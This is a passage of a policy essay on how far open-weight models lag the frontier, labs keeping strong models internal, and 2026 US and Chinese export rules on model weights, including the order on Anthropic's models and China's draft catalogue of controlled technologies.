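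The effect on other countries depends on whether followers speed up too. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that a four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's general index, or two points a month. Suppose the leader's pace now doubles to four points a month. One follower might stay exactly four months behind, while another might keep improving at its old pace of two points a month.

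| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the follower stays four months behind | Gap if the follower keeps its old pace | Lag if the follower keeps its old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 8 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 points | 16 points | 4 months |
| 8 | 16 points | 24 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 16 points | 32 points | 8 months |

To stay four months behind, the first follower must eventually double its pace too, and the gap in points still doubles. The two followers look identical for the first four months after the leader speeds up, because each is only repeating the leader's earlier progress. A steady lag measured soon after a speed-up therefore doesn't prove that a follower is keeping pace.

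Whether doubling the gap matters depends on the task. In the earlier table, increasing the lead from 300 to 600 points raises the leader's success rate on the hard task from 58 to 89 percent, but on the easy task by less than one percentage point. Faster progress at the frontier would therefore do little harm to a company that summarises calls with Qwen, but it could put a country that defends its networks against an opponent with the best model at a serious disadvantage.

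Open weights could spread part of the speed-up, because a Chinese or French laboratory can use GLM-5.3 to write code and analyse experiments. But having the best model seems to matter in research. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own research, such as analysing data and designing experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met its standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. A laboratory also needs chips to run the experiments a model suggests, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips.

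There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the doubling. METR examined only one company, and Anthropic cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up. AI also improves fastest on well-specified tasks. Four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the earlier trend, but is a single result. Followers have improved too. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's results at building exploits in about two months, without a new base model.

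The laboratories' strongest models may be further ahead than public scores indicate. Drawing on employees' accounts, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that some are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

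An unreleased model can still speed up its owner's research, and competitors cannot distil it because they never see its answers. Keeping models internal could therefore widen the real frontier gap while shrinking the measured lag, which covers only public models. Suppose American laboratories had released nothing after Fable 5.2, and a Chinese laboratory published an equally good model four months later. The measured lag would be zero, even if the American laboratories had made four more months of progress in private.

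The effect on use would be different, because American companies and hospitals gain nothing directly from a model that only its developer can run. If the leaders stopped releasing better models for long enough, the best ones available to everyone else would be open-weight, and American businesses could no longer buy something better than the rest of the world can download.

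## Export rules for model weights in Washington and Beijing

Since LLaMA, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether a model's weights crossed borders. In 2026, however, Washington briefly required a licence before foreigners could use Anthropic's best closed models, and Beijing proposed export licences for the largest Chinese models. Officials tend to restrict what they think helps a rival, so the details of their rules are some evidence of who they believe gains from a release, though imperfect evidence because existing law and companies' lobbying also shape the rules.

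### American policy on published weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It looked at marginal risk, the harm people could do with open weights beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Commey's formula likewise counts only what a release adds.

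NTIA accepted that China could use American weights to improve its own models and for military work. It also thought that American open models strengthened ties with allies, and that developers abroad would turn to other countries' models if American companies stopped publishing. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for now and monitoring them, including how long open models took to match the leading closed ones.

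In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also placed the first American export controls on model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Caixin Global (2025) reported that they also applied to weights that developers in any country had produced with American chips.

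The controls exempted published weights because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats. The controls also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since withholding a model achieves little when people can download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised how powerful a closed model had to be before the controls applied.

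The exemption cost the government almost nothing at the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model, had been trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than 40% of the limit. Officials were deciding how to treat open models that did not yet exist, and they could have changed the exemption before any were released.

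The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Its officials complained that the rule created too much paperwork and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. They did not object to the exemption for open weights. In July 2025 the administration went further and actively supported open models in its AI Action Plan. It argued that they could become global standards in business and research, and so had "geostrategic value". The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish, but promised to help start-ups and universities get computing power and to encourage small companies to use open models.

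NTIA had treated open weights mainly as a risk to monitor. A year later, after DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could attract foreign users, the White House was treating open weights as a way to do so.

### The order to Anthropic and the August framework

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

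The department had reportedly acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Officials were worried about cyber attacks, so the order is weaker evidence of what they thought about the AI race in general.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The entire order was no longer in force by 6 July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city government of Shenzhen.

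The order had a new legal basis. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to regulate remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to the whole world. One of Anthropic's customers, an American company with employees in Canada, sued.

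Whatever its legal merits, the order worked within days because the models were closed and Anthropic could cut off every user at once. But it was badly targeted. Although aimed at foreigners, it also took the two models away from American companies.

In August the White House agreed on a gentler, voluntary framework with developers. They can submit closed models for government review before release, under agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under the framework's own terms, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

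The phrase "once they've been released" protects models already on Hugging Face, which no one could withdraw anyway. It leaves open what officials would do if an American company told them it was about to publish weights as capable as Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot read the framework, so they cannot check whether another clause deals with this.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the treatment of open models might help Chinese developers. The effect is probably small, because a voluntary review takes an American closed developer some time, and a Chinese laboratory would never have submitted its models. Limits on the use of Chinese models by American organisations, like those the House chairmen proposed, are a separate issue.

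### The talks in Beijing

Chinese officials began meeting AI companies in private by June 2026 to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and participants included the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, summarises a Reuters report that the restrictions could cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials also considered making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

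The timing is consistent with Beijing responding in part to the order to Anthropic, and it may have been. But a Chinese account tied to state television says work on the draft began in the first half of the year, and China also had a domestic reason for the controls. Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. The journalist 荣 (2026) argues in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that this case did much to push the controls forward. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

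The sale would have given Meta the people who built the agent and everything they built afterwards, and China would have lost them. By contrast, when Moonshot publishes a model, its staff and its next model stay in Beijing.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

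The draft would restrict a large model if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable models. It would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the Chinese legal category for information most vital to the state, and restrict models trained on the broader category of "important data", whatever their size.

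Washington chose the limit on operations for the diffusion rule, and a Chinese laboratory would find that limit hard to reach. A well-run training job on 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach it. To reach it with Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

The limit on parameters is much easier to exceed. 荣 lists three Chinese models above it: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Parameter count is also a crude measure of ability, because a developer could keep a mixture-of-experts model under the limit by using fewer experts and training it for longer.

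The ranking test covers strong but smaller models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro with its 1.6 trillion weights. Unlike the thresholds in the other two tests, its threshold moves with the frontier, so an unchanged model can be restricted in spring and unrestricted by autumn. The result would depend on who does the ranking and which abilities they measure. Kimi K3, for example, came much closer to the frontier in general ability than in cyber security.

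A model above the limits can reach foreign users in many ways, which the draft treats very differently. A ministry spokesperson went through them in an interview that the state broadcaster 央视新闻 published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the rules |
| A new release of weights | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the company files |
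| Online service, through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the rules |
| A light version running on the user's own device | Outside the rules |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installation on other servers abroad, with the weights unpublished | Licence needed |
| Sale of the technology, or of the company that owns it, to a foreign buyer | Licence needed |

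All of that is still a proposal, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, whether by selling it abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of its owner to a foreigner. They must also register whenever the ministry tells them to. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form asks who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These questions suit a sale to one buyer but are hard to answer for a file that anyone can download.

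*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, the account tied to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. Publishing weights therefore appears to count as an export that needs registration.

English-language coverage described the registration as permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the original Chinese, the companies filed a form and went ahead, and the announcement gives the ministry no explicit power to refuse a registration. The two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the account rests on a source close to the government, which wanted to calm foreign customers.

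There is better evidence that the temporary rule has not stopped releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the announcement. If that model is as large as K3, it is well above the parameter limit. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The announcement set no date for a final catalogue, and companies must keep registering until the catalogue takes effect.

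### What a limit on weights can achieve

The best argument for limits is that a state can always publish later but can never take a release back. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 10 points to a country if the model proves harmless, that it costs 50 if the model proves dangerous, and that the chance of danger is one in ten. (The numbers are invented.) Publishing at once is worth 4 points on average:

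0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Now suppose the government requires a month of testing first, which reduces the benefit by 1 point. The average rises to 8.1 if the tests catch every dangerous model and falls to 3.1 if they catch none. In this example, the delay is worthwhile if the tests catch at least 18 percent of dangerous models, which is a low threshold. Z.ai followed the same reasoning when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks without a government order.

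If someone else publishes an equally dangerous model during the month, the harm happens anyway and the country that waited only loses users. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on what substitutes exist. An American ban on publishing models like Amazon's Ergo would deprive China of nothing, because China has better models. A Chinese ban on publishing models like Kimi K3.1 Pro would set foreign companies back by at most 84 days, which is how far Ergo trails Kimi, and Kimi's users would switch to Amazon.

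A limit has an effect only if no one else is about to publish an equally good model. That is most likely for a model at the frontier, or if the United States and China both impose limits. Joint limits would be hard to maintain, because once one country stopped publishing, the other could win all the users who wanted open weights by continuing. The ministry's spokesperson did say that China wanted talks with other countries, as equals, on preventing the uncontrolled spread of AI. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a government can see a public release but not weights that pass privately between a laboratory and an army.

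A state that limits exports of model weights also loses some help from foreigners, such as the faster software and extra computing power that outsiders supplied for Kimi K3. If those outsiders could not get new versions, they would put their work into another country's model.

The post on DeepSeek and MiniMax also argues for openness on the grounds that open weights let many more institutions check a model's safety. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. The tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 support this, since American, British and Japanese institutes and several companies all examined the company's models. But finding a danger in published weights comes too late to contain it, so testing helps most when testers get the model before its release.

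Chinese analysts who support the draft make a different argument in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They say China used to import most of its technology but now exports a good deal, so it needs to keep core technology from leaving the country. This argument fits chip design and the sale of companies like Manus, but it fits published models poorly, and the draft doesn't restrict them.

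### Open below the frontier, cautious at it?

Washington and Beijing both support open models in general but are more cautious near the frontier, so their policies look similar on the surface. A sensible reason for this approach is that releasing a model behind the frontier gives rivals little they lack and brings users and outside help, whereas releasing one at the frontier gives away part of a lead and possibly a dangerous capability that no one else has.

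The diffusion rule followed almost exactly this logic, setting a high limit and exempting any model weaker than the best open model. The Trump administration dropped the rule, and American measures since then have followed a different logic. The order of June 2026 and the framework of August both concern closed models, because the best American models are closed. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier, so Washington has never had to decide how to treat one at the frontier.

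China's draft fits the pattern even less well. It does set its limits near the top of the range, but a company that exceeds them can still publish its weights with an automatic licence. It would need an ordinary licence to install the same model privately for one customer in Jakarta. A government worried mainly about foreigners getting the model would restrict publication more tightly than private installation, because publication gives the model to everyone, including the American armed forces.

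The difference makes sense if Beijing thinks that publishing benefits China and that private transfers mostly benefit the buyer. Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts that a player in second place would take this view, and that China's view would change if it took the lead. The draft would make a change in policy easy because it still requires a licence, which officials could stop granting automatically without a new law.

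The two governments also differ over online services, which the American order treated as exports and China's draft does not restrict. Offering a model as an online service keeps its weights in the country, but foreigners can still use its dangerous abilities and train their own models on its answers. The United States has more to lose from both, because its closed models are the ones others most want to distil.

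American export law has long excluded technology that is already public, and China's draft does the same. The exemptions for published weights may therefore reflect legal habit and the difficulty of policing downloads as much as any view about who gains. Legal habit does not explain everything, since China's automatic licence applies to weights that are not yet public, and Biden's officials gave their own reason for the American exemption.

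The post tied to state television draws a sharper contrast, claiming that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals while Beijing applies one technical standard to all. The draft is less even-handed, because it would ease exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

China's policy on publishing model weights may first become strict in cyber security. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. GLM-5.3 can do some of both, but it is exempt because its weights were public before the announcement. Z.ai's next model won't be exempt. If officials decide that a general model able to build exploits counts as banned technology, an automatic licence presumably won't help, because the catalogue allows no exports of banned technology.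 If they decide that only specialised hacking tools count, Z.ai can go on publishing as before.
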